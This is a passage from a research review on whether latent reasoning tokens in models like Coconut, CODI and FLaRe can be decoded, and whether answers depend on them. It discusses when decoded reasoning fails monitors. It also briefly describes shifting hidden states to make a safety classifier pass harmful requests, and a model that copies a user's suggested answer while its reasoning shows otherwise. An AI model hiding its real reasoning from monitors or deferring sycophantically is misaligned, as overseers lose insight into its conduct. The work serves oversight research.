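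Latent tokens could still matter in ways that don't change the top answer. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every latent token with the average token for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic puzzles but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic. Those drops probably overstate what the tokens contribute. Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 33.1% to 7.1%, far below the 16.8% of a model trained to answer directly, so the averaged tokens seem to have disrupted the model's computation as well as removing information.

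A fairer control is a model that has learned to answer both with and without latent tokens. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) trained a single CODI model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after six latent tokens, depending on markers in the prompt. All three modes benefit from the written solutions in the training data, which the direct-answer models in earlier comparisons were not trained on.

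Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained 12 models this way. Their accuracy on two of the datasets was:

| Three-mode model | GSM8K-Aug, direct | GSM8K-Aug, latent | GSM8K-Aug, written | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent | ProsQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
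| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate GPT-2 models for ProsQA, Coconut scored 98.0% and the direct-answer model scored 76.0%. The three-mode model shows no such gap, so the apparent 22-point benefit of latent reasoning most likely came from training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about this task after deleting the latent tokens from fine-tuned Coconut models.

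The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Latent tokens changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points in the three-mode models, which suggests they are nearly useless there too, although the three-mode Coconut on GPT-2 may have learned to rely on them less. It scored 11 points lower with latent tokens than the ordinary Coconut did. Results also vary between training runs. For CODI on Llama, Cywinski and colleagues measured a gain of 4.9 points on GSM8K, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured a loss of 2.4. Both are far from the 24.7-point gap that the CODI paper reports between separately trained models. In Cywinski and colleagues' three-mode model, latent tokens added 15.6 points on MultiArith, another arithmetic set, and nothing on a set of common-sense questions.

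A tester therefore has to repeat this check for every combination of model and task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe dropped the logic puzzles at this stage and continued with the ordinary models on arithmetic, where stopping early did change the answers.

### Searching for a known solution

The next test looks for a gold trace in the latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied vocabulary projection at each latent position and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. There are seven positions to read, because the final hidden state also has a projection even though the model doesn't feed it back. The search then works backwards:

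1. It checks that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model writes its answer.
2. It looks for the operands of the last equation at earlier positions.
3. If an operand is the result of another equation, it looks for that equation's operands at positions earlier still.
4. It counts the trace as found if every number turns up in a workable order.

In the crossword problem from the first section, the gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top ten tokens of Coconut on GPT-2 include these numbers:

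| Position | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the solution | 3, 10 | 30 | 5, 8 | 40 | 70 |

Each result comes after both of its operands, so the search finds the whole trace. The search excludes "×" and "+" because latent tokens rarely project to operators.

CODI on GPT-2 gives a different result. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, the shop sells 4 for $5, and the model has to work out what he spends in 30 days. The solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75. The top token is "60" at the first position and "15" at the third, but the search finds none of the operands that came from the question. The trace therefore counts as found only if the search may take operands from the question, rather than needing every operand to appear in a latent token.

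Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search both ways on problems that the models answered correctly. They also accepted alternative correct solutions, with a median of five solutions per problem:

| Model | Operands must appear in latent tokens | Operands may come from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |

With only the original gold trace and the stricter rule, the figure for Coconut on GPT-2 was 54%.

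For three of the four models, the reasoning is mostly unreadable under the strict rule but readable about two times in three under the looser one. Both results are correct because the rules test for different things. The strict rule requires the latent tokens to contain whole equations, apart from the operators. The looser rule requires only the intermediate results in a sensible order, and the search supplies the rest of each equation.

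Intermediate results are enough for some purposes, since an auditor who sees "60" and "15" can often work out what happened. But the looser rule is very easy to satisfy on short problems. If a model correctly answers a one-step problem whose operands are both in the question, the search succeeds without finding anything in the latent tokens.

### Comparing with chance

Ten tokens at each of seven positions yield up to 70 entries. If these included 25 different whole numbers between 1 and 100, the list would contain a randomly chosen intermediate result from that range a quarter of the time. Longer lists would contain almost any solution.

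To measure this effect, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps and searched for those instead. The search found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with operands from the question allowed. The rates of 65% to 93% for gold traces are far higher, so the length of the lists doesn't explain them.

This baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, though. When the model answers correctly, the gold trace passes the first check automatically, while a random trace passes only if its final number is among the top ten. The random trace's operands also come from a different problem, so the question is little help in producing them. A harder baseline would use false solutions made from the question's own numbers, such as 2 × 4 = 8 in the yogurt problem. It would show whether the latent tokens contain the right calculation or just numbers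 that could be produced from the same question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also ran the search on problems that the models got wrong. With the looser rule, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of them. One problem asks how much money Bailey had at the start if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, apparently by adding 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, was only sixth on its list.

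They suggest that readability could indicate a correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports something similar for written reasoning, where recoverable information is spread more widely across correct solutions than incorrect ones. But part of the gap in the latent models comes from the search. In about half the wrong answers, the correct number wasn't among the top ten at the answer position, so the search failed at its first check regardless of what the latent tokens contained.

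The search also misses some traces that a person would recognise. In a problem about crabs, Coconut skipped an addition and summed three numbers at once, which none of the listed solutions did. In another problem, it seemed to store 30% as "30", while the gold trace had 30/100. The choice of ten tokens also suits some models better than others. Ten tokens typically covered at least 90% of the probability for three of the models, but CODI on Llama spread its probability so widely that covering the same share took 5,000 tokens.

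### Other measures of readability

Suleymanzade and colleagues tested MUX, whose training directly shapes the projection of each latent token. They took the five highest-scoring tokens at each position and calculated two scores:

- Recall is the share of a step's tokens that appear among the five.
- Step alignment is the share of latent tokens whose list overlaps most with their own step, rather than with another step of the solution.

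Suppose a latent token stands for the step "5*8=40" and its list is "40", "=", "5", "8" and "/". The list contains four of the step's five tokens, so recall is 80%. It shares only "=" with another step, "10*3=30", so it matches its own step better and the latent token is correctly aligned.

On Llama 3.2 1B, MUX had a recall of 68.6% and a step alignment of 70.2%. CODI's recall was 12.5%. Removing the CODI-style comparison at the end of the reasoning barely changed either of MUX's scores, which suggests that the targets for individual steps make the tokens readable.

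Suleymanzade and colleagues compare MUX with other models but give no chance baseline, though chance agreement isn't negligible. Nearly every step contains "=", so a list that always includes it gets one of the five tokens in "5*8=40" right. In a three-step solution, picking a step at random would give a step alignment of 33%. Pairing each list with the step at the same position in a different problem would measure how much agreement arises by chance.

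The comparison probably also understates how much information CODI's latent tokens contain. The scores compare each latent token with the reasoning step of the same number, but nothing in CODI's training sets up this order. CODI on Llama often stores the first result at the third position and the second at the fifth. Recall counts such results as missing, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search accepts them. A low recall can therefore mean that the information is absent or that it is at a different position.

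MUX scored higher still on MNNS, the puzzle about choosing plus and minus signs. Its latent tokens had a recall of 90.4% for all the sums reachable at each step, compared with 13.6% for Coconut. For the single sum on the path to the best answer, recall was 90.3%. The second score adds little, because that sum is always one of the reachable ones, and a model that lists them all will include it without having picked it out.

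Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, used structural probes, which compare latent tokens with the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning out. They took 1,000 GSM8K problems, averaged the latent tokens that roughly corresponded to each written step, and ran three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Comparison reported |
|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment | Whether problems that lie close together in one set of vectors also do so in the other | None |
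| Linear map | Whether one learned matrix can turn latent tokens into the hidden states of written steps | Cosine similarity 0.61 higher than with no map |
| Vocabulary projection | Whether the top token matches the written step | 38% accuracy, "> Random" |

The tests don't establish their conclusion that latent tokens are compressed but faithful versions of the written steps. Both sets of vectors come from the same questions, so vectors for problems on similar topics could be close together in each set even if neither set contained any reasoning. A learned map can also do much better than no map just by moving every vector towards the average hidden state of a written step.

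The linear map may also overfit. With about three steps per problem, 1,000 problems give some 3,000 pairs of vectors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and a linear map of that size can usually fit 3,000 pairs exactly, even if the vectors are paired at random. Chang and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test problems for the map. A better comparison would be to train a second map on shuffled pairs and test both maps on new problems. The vocabulary test needs a stronger baseline too, such as always guessing the most common token.

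Chang and colleagues also found that removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of answers. By the first check in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's procedure, most answers didn't need the latent tokens, however closely the tokens resembled written steps.

High similarity can even accompany worse results. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) compared five systems that insert latent tokens between looking at an image and answering a question about it. Systems whose latent tokens were more similar to their targets tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. The sample is small, and images differ from arithmetic, but the result is a reason not to use similarity as a measure of good reasoning.

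### Reading without knowing the solution

A monitor has no gold trace for a new problem, and a list of numbers may fit several calculations. In the yogurt problem, "15" could come from 60 ÷ 4, as in the correct solution, or from 30 ÷ 2. Editing the question can distinguish between these calculations. If the shop sells 3 yogurts for $5 instead of 4, the first calculation gives 20 and the second still gives 15.

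Dilgren and Wiegreffe turned this idea into a method called forward chaining:

1. At each latent position, take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step.
2. List the sums, differences, products and quotients of two or three numbers that give this result. The operands can come from the question, from earlier results or from the list at a nearby earlier position.
3. For each candidate equation, make three edited versions of the question, each with one operand changed.
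4. Run the model on each version and check whether the number at the same position changes as the equation predicts.
5. Join the verified equations into a solution, working backwards from the answer.

The main example is a puzzle that CODI on Llama solved. Ali has won 22 medals for counting, and Izzy has 5 fewer. The total number of medals given out is 10 times the number they have together. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

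The highest-ranked whole number at the third position is 17, and two equations can produce it:

| Candidate equation | Edit to the question | Predicted number | Number at the third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 22 − 10 = 17 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 + 22 − 10 = 17 | 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 + 22 − 10 = 17 | 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 |
| 22 − 5 = 17 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 − 5 = 17 | 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 |
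| 22 − 5 = 17 | 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 |

The false equation passes one of the three checks, and the true one passes all three. 22 + 17 = 39 then passes three checks at the fifth position, and 39 × 10 = 390 passes two at the answer. The complete solution therefore counts as verified if each step needs one or two passes, but not if each needs three.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe allowed some failures because an edit can make the model miscalculate or reorganise its solution. When 5 became 6, the model answered 400 instead of 380. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of correctly answered problems with a verified solution depended on the threshold:

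| Passes required for each step | Problems with a verified solution |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

The 93% figure is the least reliable. Adding one to 22 raises the result of both candidate equations for 17 by one, so that edit can't distinguish them, and the lowest threshold would accept the false equation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't report how often the method verifies a false solution by chance. Requiring three passes protects best against false solutions, but it also rejects some true ones.

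Coconut on GPT-2 was again the most readable model. The rate for Coconut on Llama was up to 49 points lower, while the two CODI models differed by no more than 8 points. The rate for Coconut on GPT-2 was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model may skip steps when it gets a problem wrong, and that this may cause the error.

Cywinski and colleagues found that readable latent reasoning is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. They gave their CODI model 1,000 three-step problems made from 20 templates. In one, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2. The results of the first two steps, 8 and 16, appeared at the third and fifth latent positions. Across all the problems, the correct intermediate results had high probability at these positions even when the final answer was wrong. The last step, 8 +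 16 = 24, didn't appear because the training solutions leave it out, so an error in that step would follow a readable and correct trace.

A verified solution may also give the wrong order of events. In the medal puzzle, "39" was already the highest-ranked number at the second position, before "17" appeared at the third. Forward chaining found no equation for 39 at the second position and moved on. When 22 became 23, the number at that position changed to 41, the correct new total. The model had apparently worked out the sum by the second position, but the recovered solution places it three positions later.

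The edits show that the projected numbers change with the question as an equation predicts. They don't show that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no such claim. Testing that requires intervening on the latent tokens themselves, which Cywinski and colleagues also tried.

### Testing open-ended reasoning

Forward chaining works only when each step has one definite result, the possible operators are few and known, and at least one operand traces back to the question. In addition, no two numbers can be the same, and each must be a single token because vocabulary projection shows only single tokens. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met these last two conditions. Logic puzzles cause trouble because many of their steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

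Longer solutions are also harder to recover, and real reasoning models often take hundreds of steps. When operands could come from the question, the backward search found 99% of two-step solutions in Coconut on GPT-2 but 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the share fell from 85% to 20%.

The training data probably helped as well. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may lead them to store the intermediate results a person would write down. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained by reinforcement learning without written examples could develop representations that vocabulary projection can't decode.

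Suppose a model has to recommend one of two suppliers, based on their prices, delivery times and safety records. There is no single gold trace, and the important content is a reason, such as "the cheaper supplier has had two fires", rather than a number. Testing whether its latent tokens are readable would need several changes:

- A decoder that can write phrases, and a judge that compares their meaning with several acceptable lines of reasoning.
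- A baseline in which the same decoder receives only the question and the model's recommendation. If its text gives the deciding reason 80% of the time with the latent tokens and 70% without them, the tokens account for only 10 points.
- A second baseline with latent tokens from a different problem, to catch text that would sound right for any pair of suppliers.
- Edits with predictable effects. Swapping the two safety records should change what the decoded text says about safety and leave the prices alone.
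- Separate results for long problems and wrong answers, where the arithmetic tests found less.

The hardest part is knowing the model's real reason. A developer could control the reason by training two versions of the model, one that chooses suppliers by price and one that chooses them by safety. When both versions recommend the same supplier in response to the same question, a decoder can tell them apart only by using the latent tokens. The developer would first have to confirm, as with the arithmetic models, that neither version makes its choice before latent reasoning begins.

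## Testing whether the answer depends on the decoded reasoning

A latent token can contain a correct intermediate result that the model never uses. Forward chaining can't rule this out, because editing the question may change the number in the token and the answer independently.

To find out whether the answer depends on the latent tokens, a tester has to change something and watch the answer. Three tests do this, from weakest to strongest:

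- Delete or scramble the latent tokens, to see whether the model needs them at all.
- Edit the question so that an intermediate value and the answer change, to see whether the answer keeps up with the required reasoning.
- Replace a latent token with one from a matched problem, and predict the new answer from what the new token should mean.

Only the replacement test checks whether a token has the effect that its decoded text implies.

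### Deleting or scrambling latent tokens

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one of six latent tokens to zero, lets the model recompute everything after it, and counts how many answers change. It tests Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1B Llama model and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, zeroing a single token changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, it mostly changed less than 10%. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and stronger models' answers changed less often.

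The same paper measures how changing one step affects later ones by zeroing the step, having the model answer early from a later step, and recording how far the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens move. In written reasoning, at least 60% of the measured influence ran from one step to the next. In latent reasoning, much more of it skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran directly from an early token to the last. Six decoded steps may therefore look like a chain in which each supports the next, even though the model's computation is structured differently.

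Deleting or zeroing a token can also disrupt the model's computation, as the averaged tokens in the previous section seem to have done. When Chang and colleagues removed all latent tokens, 10.7% of their model's answers changed, but when they replaced them with the latent tokens of another problem, only 2.5% changed. The replacements had the wrong content but a familiar form, so most of the changes after removal probably came from the disruption rather than from lost content.

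Replacing the latent tokens left 97.5% of the answers unchanged, while replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95% of them. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the latent replacement as a successful transfer of a reasoning plan, because a score for the direction of the change was higher for latent tokens (48.3%) than for written reasoning (30.0%).

They also shifted an early latent token towards the correct answer. Rotating the token towards a vector associated with the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it a small step along the gradient of the answer's probability changed 24.1%. These edits show that the token can steer the output, but not that it normally contains a reasoning step, because following the gradient favours whichever answer is chosen.

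Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, altered tokens in a more targeted way. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, the logic puzzles from the previous section, using Coconut with five latent tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' hidden states, and shifted those states just enough for the classifier to label a harmful request harmless. If the shifted tokens guided the response, the model should comply with the request.

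| Model | Success after shifting written reasoning | Success after shifting latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 10% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 12% | 0% |

The two Llama models show a large gap, but Qwen hardly shows one. A written chain also usually has many more than five tokens, so shifting it changes more of the information available to the model.

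### Editing the question

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited ProsQA puzzles so that the correct answer switched to the other option. For example, in the earlier puzzle about whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, changing "Every wug is a blicket" to "Every wug is a gorple" reverses the answer. A search program confirmed the new answer for each of 405 pairs. Responsiveness is the share of originally correct answers that switch to the new correct answer after the edit.

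They repeated the test throughout Coconut's training on GPT-2, in which each stage turns one more written step into a latent token:

| Epoch | Latent tokens | Accuracy on the original puzzles | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28% |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8% | 20% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 17% |

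The model's accuracy rose during training, but its responsiveness fell sharply. By the end, when a puzzle was changed so that it had a different answer, the model usually still gave the old one. A model with written reasoning was less accurate but had a responsiveness of 72.5%. CODI's responsiveness was close to zero from the first epoch and reached only 3.8%.

Responsiveness fell most sharply when the third step became latent, with the largest drop on three-step puzzles, which no longer had any written reasoning. To test whether the switch or longer training caused this, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two latent tokens for six more epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell to 44% in the first epoch with three latent tokens. At epoch 48, the model's accuracy was 96.8% on edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% on edits to the same puzzles that reversed it,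 so the model hadn't become generally fragile.

Low responsiveness to edits shows that the answer doesn't follow the required reasoning, but a model can be highly responsive without drawing its answer from the latent tokens. Jin and colleagues exchanged latent tokens between the original and edited versions of each puzzle at epochs 15, 16 and 48, and only two of 2,430 answers changed. At epoch 15 the model still responded to most edits, so it must have gotten the relevant information mainly from the question and the remaining written steps.

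They tried two ways of keeping some of the supervision that written steps provide:

- Latent supervision trains the vocabulary projection of each latent token to give the first token of the concept that the replaced step reached. For "Every dax is a wug", the target is the start of "wug".
- Stage replay sends 30% of the training examples back to an earlier stage, where at least one step is still written.

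Jin and colleagues ran each finished model in two ways, once with all six latent tokens and once with two latent tokens followed by written steps:

| Training | Accuracy, fully latent | Responsiveness, fully latent | Accuracy, partly written | Responsiveness, partly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Latent supervision | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Stage replay | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
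| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

A readable target almost tripled how often answers followed the edit, and it also made the fully latent model more accurate. But about 70% of the originally correct answers still did not follow the edit. Replay helped only when the model then wrote out its later steps, which favours designs that interleave latent tokens with text. These experiments cover one small model and one kind of puzzle.

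### Swapping in a latent token from a matched problem

Suppose a baker makes 9 trays of 4 rolls, sells 6 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. A second baker makes 7 trays of 4, sells 8 and also packs bags of 2. A model solves each problem with three latent tokens, which decode to these results:

| | First token | Second token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baker | 9 × 4 = 36 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 |
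| Second baker | 7 × 4 = 28 | 28 − 8 = 20 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| First baker, with the second baker's first token | 28 | 28 − 6 = 22 | 22 ÷ 2 = 11 |

The tester runs the model on the first problem, replaces its first latent token with the one from the second problem, and lets the model recompute everything after it. Otherwise, the model could still get "30" from the old second token. The predicted answer, 11, is the answer to neither original problem, so the model can reach it only by combining the new 28 with the first baker's 6 and 2.

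| Answer | Outcome | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The answer follows the swap | The later computation used the token as 28 |
| 15 | The answer ignores the swap | The model got its answer elsewhere, perhaps by working out 9 × 4 again from the question |
| 10 | The model copies the other problem's answer | The token contained the final answer as well as, or instead of, the first step |
| Anything else | The calculation breaks | The token affects the answer, but perhaps only because the model can't process the mismatch |

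A single answer of 11 could be luck, so the tester needs many such pairs. A model that answers 15 may still normally use the token and fall back on the question only when the two disagree. This is still a problem for a monitor, because the model can then act against what the token appears to mean.

### Finding where the effect is stored

In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) used the same kind of prediction to find which part of the model's memory carries an intermediate result. Each layer caches two vectors for a position, a key that determines how much later positions draw on that position and a value that contains the information they receive.

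Ding and colleagues copied parts of one problem's cache into the cache of a matched problem. In one example, the problem receiving the copy says that Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red, leaving 13 balls. The other problem leaves 11 red balls. If the model combined that 11 with Alice's 8 blue balls, it would get 19, so they checked whether 19 became the most probable of a fixed set of candidate answers, usually four.

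In the main CODI model, built on GPT-2, copying only the values at the latent positions almost always produced the predicted answer. Copying them in two of the 12 layers was enough in 88% to 91% of cases. Copying the keys alone, or only the current hidden state, had much less effect, as did copying latent values from problems that shared the final answer but not the full calculation. When Ding and colleagues replaced the values in the later layers with those of a random problem, the original answer remained the most probable in only 21% of cases. In this model, the latent values were therefore sufficient to change the answer and necessary to keep it.

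The information was spread over several positions. Copying only the last latent position worked 20% of the time, while copying three or more worked at least 98% of the time. Swapping a single latent token in such a model may therefore have no visible effect, even though the tokens together affect the answer.

Ding and colleagues also tested their own GPT-2 version of SIM-CoT, which trains latent tokens with a decoder. Copying values from the same two layers worked in 96% to 99% of cases. But the original answer still ranked first 61% of the time after random replacements, so the evidence that this model's answer depends on those values is weaker.

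The CODI result did not replicate across training runs. Three newly trained CODI models were accurate, but copying values from the same two layers worked only 5% to 14% of the time. Copying the whole cache worked 87% to 91% of the time, so the cache still contained the information, but neither the latent positions nor the question alone accounted for most of the effect.

In 8-billion-parameter models, the effect came from the cached question instead. On two-step arithmetic, copying it always produced the predicted answer, while copying the latent part never did. The cached question was enough to determine the answer before latent reasoning began, so the model had either finished the calculation by then or went back to the numbers in the question when it answered. Text decoded from these latent tokens could therefore be correct even if the tokens had no effect on the answer.

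### FLaRe, the closest test of a decodable design

FLaRe is the best case for checking decoded text against the model's behaviour, because its decoder writes out complete equations, which the model never receives. In its second training stage, FLaRe generates solutions to new questions and learns only from those that decode to the correct answer.

Ouali and colleagues first checked how often they could read every intermediate result of the reference solution, including the final one, in the right order. For CODI, Coconut and PCCoT, they used the top token from vocabulary projection.

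| Model | All results readable in order |
|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 46.0% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 48.6% |
| CODI | 38.5% |
| Coconut | 19.1% |
| PCCoT | 7.8% |
| Direct-answer model with six blank positions | 3.8% |

Random values matched in at most 0.3% of cases. The comparison is somewhat strict on FLaRe because its text must contain each complete number, while for the other models only the number's first token is needed. Correct solutions that use different steps count as failures.

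To test dependence, Ouali and colleagues paired 824 questions with twins that differ in one number. For example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question asks how old he will be in three years. The solution is 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19. The researchers gave the model the original question together with the latent tokens it had produced for the twin:

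| Model | Gives the twin's answer | Gives the twin's answer, clean pairs | Keeps the original answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% | 51.6% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 76.1% | 15.0% | 47.7% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% | 19.8% | 48.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 62.3% | 20.8% | 51.6% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% | 29.5% | 63.2% |

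Clean pairs are those where the model answers both questions correctly without a swap. They matter because a "neither" result doesn't always mean that the swap broke the calculation. In at least 96% of FLaRe's "neither" cases, the model also got the twin wrong without a swap, so the twin's latent tokens were already leading to a wrong answer.

A further test combines reading with swapping. It uses only twins whose changed number alters an intermediate result:

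| Model | Answer is the twin's | Decoded reasoning shows the twin's values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |

When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, its decoded text showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time. But when the text showed the twin's values, the answer followed the twin only about half the time. Ouali and colleagues explain that the reasoning usually went wrong after the value they checked. CODI's answers followed the twin almost as often as FLaRe's, but its projected tokens usually didn't show the twin's values. Coconut's tokens often showed the twin's values, but its answers didn't follow them.

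FLaRe clearly does better, but the swap has a weakness that the baker example avoids. It replaces all the latent tokens at once, and the solutions FLaRe learns to encode end with the answer. A model could therefore pass by copying "19" from its latent tokens and ignoring the "16". The test shows that the answer depends on the latent tokens, but doesn't show that it depends on each decoded step.

Reasoning can become more readable while the answer depends on it less. The second training stage raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% and made slightly more solutions readable, but on clean pairs the answer followed the swap less often. When Ouali and colleagues supplied latent tokens from an unrelated question, the first-stage model's accuracy fell to 5.9%, while the second-stage model's fell only to 21.6%. The second-stage model had learned to get more of its answers directly from the question,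 much as Coconut did on the logic puzzles.

### Why the findings conflict

Swapping in latent tokens from another question changes nearly every answer in some experiments and very few in others. Much of the difference comes from the task. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one with open answers and one with two options. At the end of training, the swap changed 93% of the open answers but only 11% of the choices. With two options, a model may be able to pick the more plausible number without doing the whole calculation. Chance also matters, because a random choice between two options stays the same half the time, while almost any error changes an open numerical answer. Chance doesn't explain why the share of changed answers rose during training with open answers (from 89%) and fell with two options (from 33%), though the two models also had different starting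 points.

Zhang and colleagues found little dependence when they exchanged latent tokens between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy before and after, written | Answers changed, written | Accuracy before and after, latent | Answers changed, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
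| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

They conclude that latent tokens are placeholders. But these models had learned to use latent tokens on logic puzzles, so there was little reason to expect the tokens to contain anything useful about a general-knowledge question. The experiment is good evidence that latent reasoning doesn't carry over to a new kind of task, but much weaker evidence about how a model uses latent tokens on the task it was trained on.

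Model size probably explains some of the remaining differences. A larger model can do more of a short calculation while processing the prompt, which fits both Ding and colleagues' 8B results and the smaller effects of zeroing tokens in stronger models. Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B also followed few of the twin swaps, and in the previous section's early-stopping tests, it depended on its latent tokens much less than Coconut on GPT-2 did.

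The tests also measure different things. Jin and colleagues' 93% includes every changed answer, even those where the calculation broke. Ouali and colleagues count only answers that changed in the predicted way. A model could score very high on the first measure and zero on the second. Ding and colleagues got different results from separately trained copies of CODI, so a developer has to test the exact model it plans to release.

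### Whether supervision removes useful alternatives

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that weakly supervised latent tokens let models take shortcuts. Stronger supervision reduces the shortcuts, but the tokens then hold fewer alternative lines of reasoning. If this is true in general, making latent tokens match readable steps would weaken their ability to hold several alternatives at once, which is one of the main hopes for latent reasoning.

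Other evidence supports the first half of the trade-off. Latent supervision made Jin and colleagues' model more responsive. Zhang and colleagues showed that weakly supervised models easily pick up shortcuts. They trained Coconut on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and added passages that hinted at the correct answer. The model scored nearly 100% when the hints were right, 13% without hints and almost zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. It came to rely on the shortcut once training introduced latent tokens, although further training on the same hints could also have contributed.

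The second half is less certain because it depends on the supervision targets. A target that names one step trains the model to represent one step. MUX's search targets instead list every possibility, and MUX still had the highest accuracy on both of its search tasks. But the models were tiny, and a program could list all the possibilities in advance, whereas ordinary written solutions usually give only one route.

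FLaRe keeps alternative solutions in separate attempts instead of mixing them in a single vector. Across 16 random starting points, the first-stage model produced at least one correct decoded solution for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 61.2% from a single attempt. Adding noise to the latent tokens of CODI, Coconut or PCCoT improved results by no more than five points. Each FLaRe attempt decodes to one solution, which is easier to read than a mixture, but the model has to run 16 times.

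A latent vector can also encode alternatives that don't affect the answer. On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* found that a separate readout of the latent tokens still detected support for both answers until the last step, while the model's own answer probabilities favoured one side early on. Training a pretrained model to keep its latent reasoning readable probably sacrifices little, because fine-tuned Coconut models had little useful superposition to lose.

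## Monitoring a model through its decoded reasoning

Decoded reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Swapping latent tokens tests faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A monitor instead needs a signal that predicts the behaviour it is meant to detect, and an incomplete trace can provide one. Suppose a user suggests that the answer to a problem is 60. The model's latent tokens decode to a calculation that ends in 80, but the model answers 60. The trace is unfaithful because the calculation didn't produce the answer, but the contradiction is a good reason to suspect that the model copied the user's suggestion.

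### A test with suggested answers

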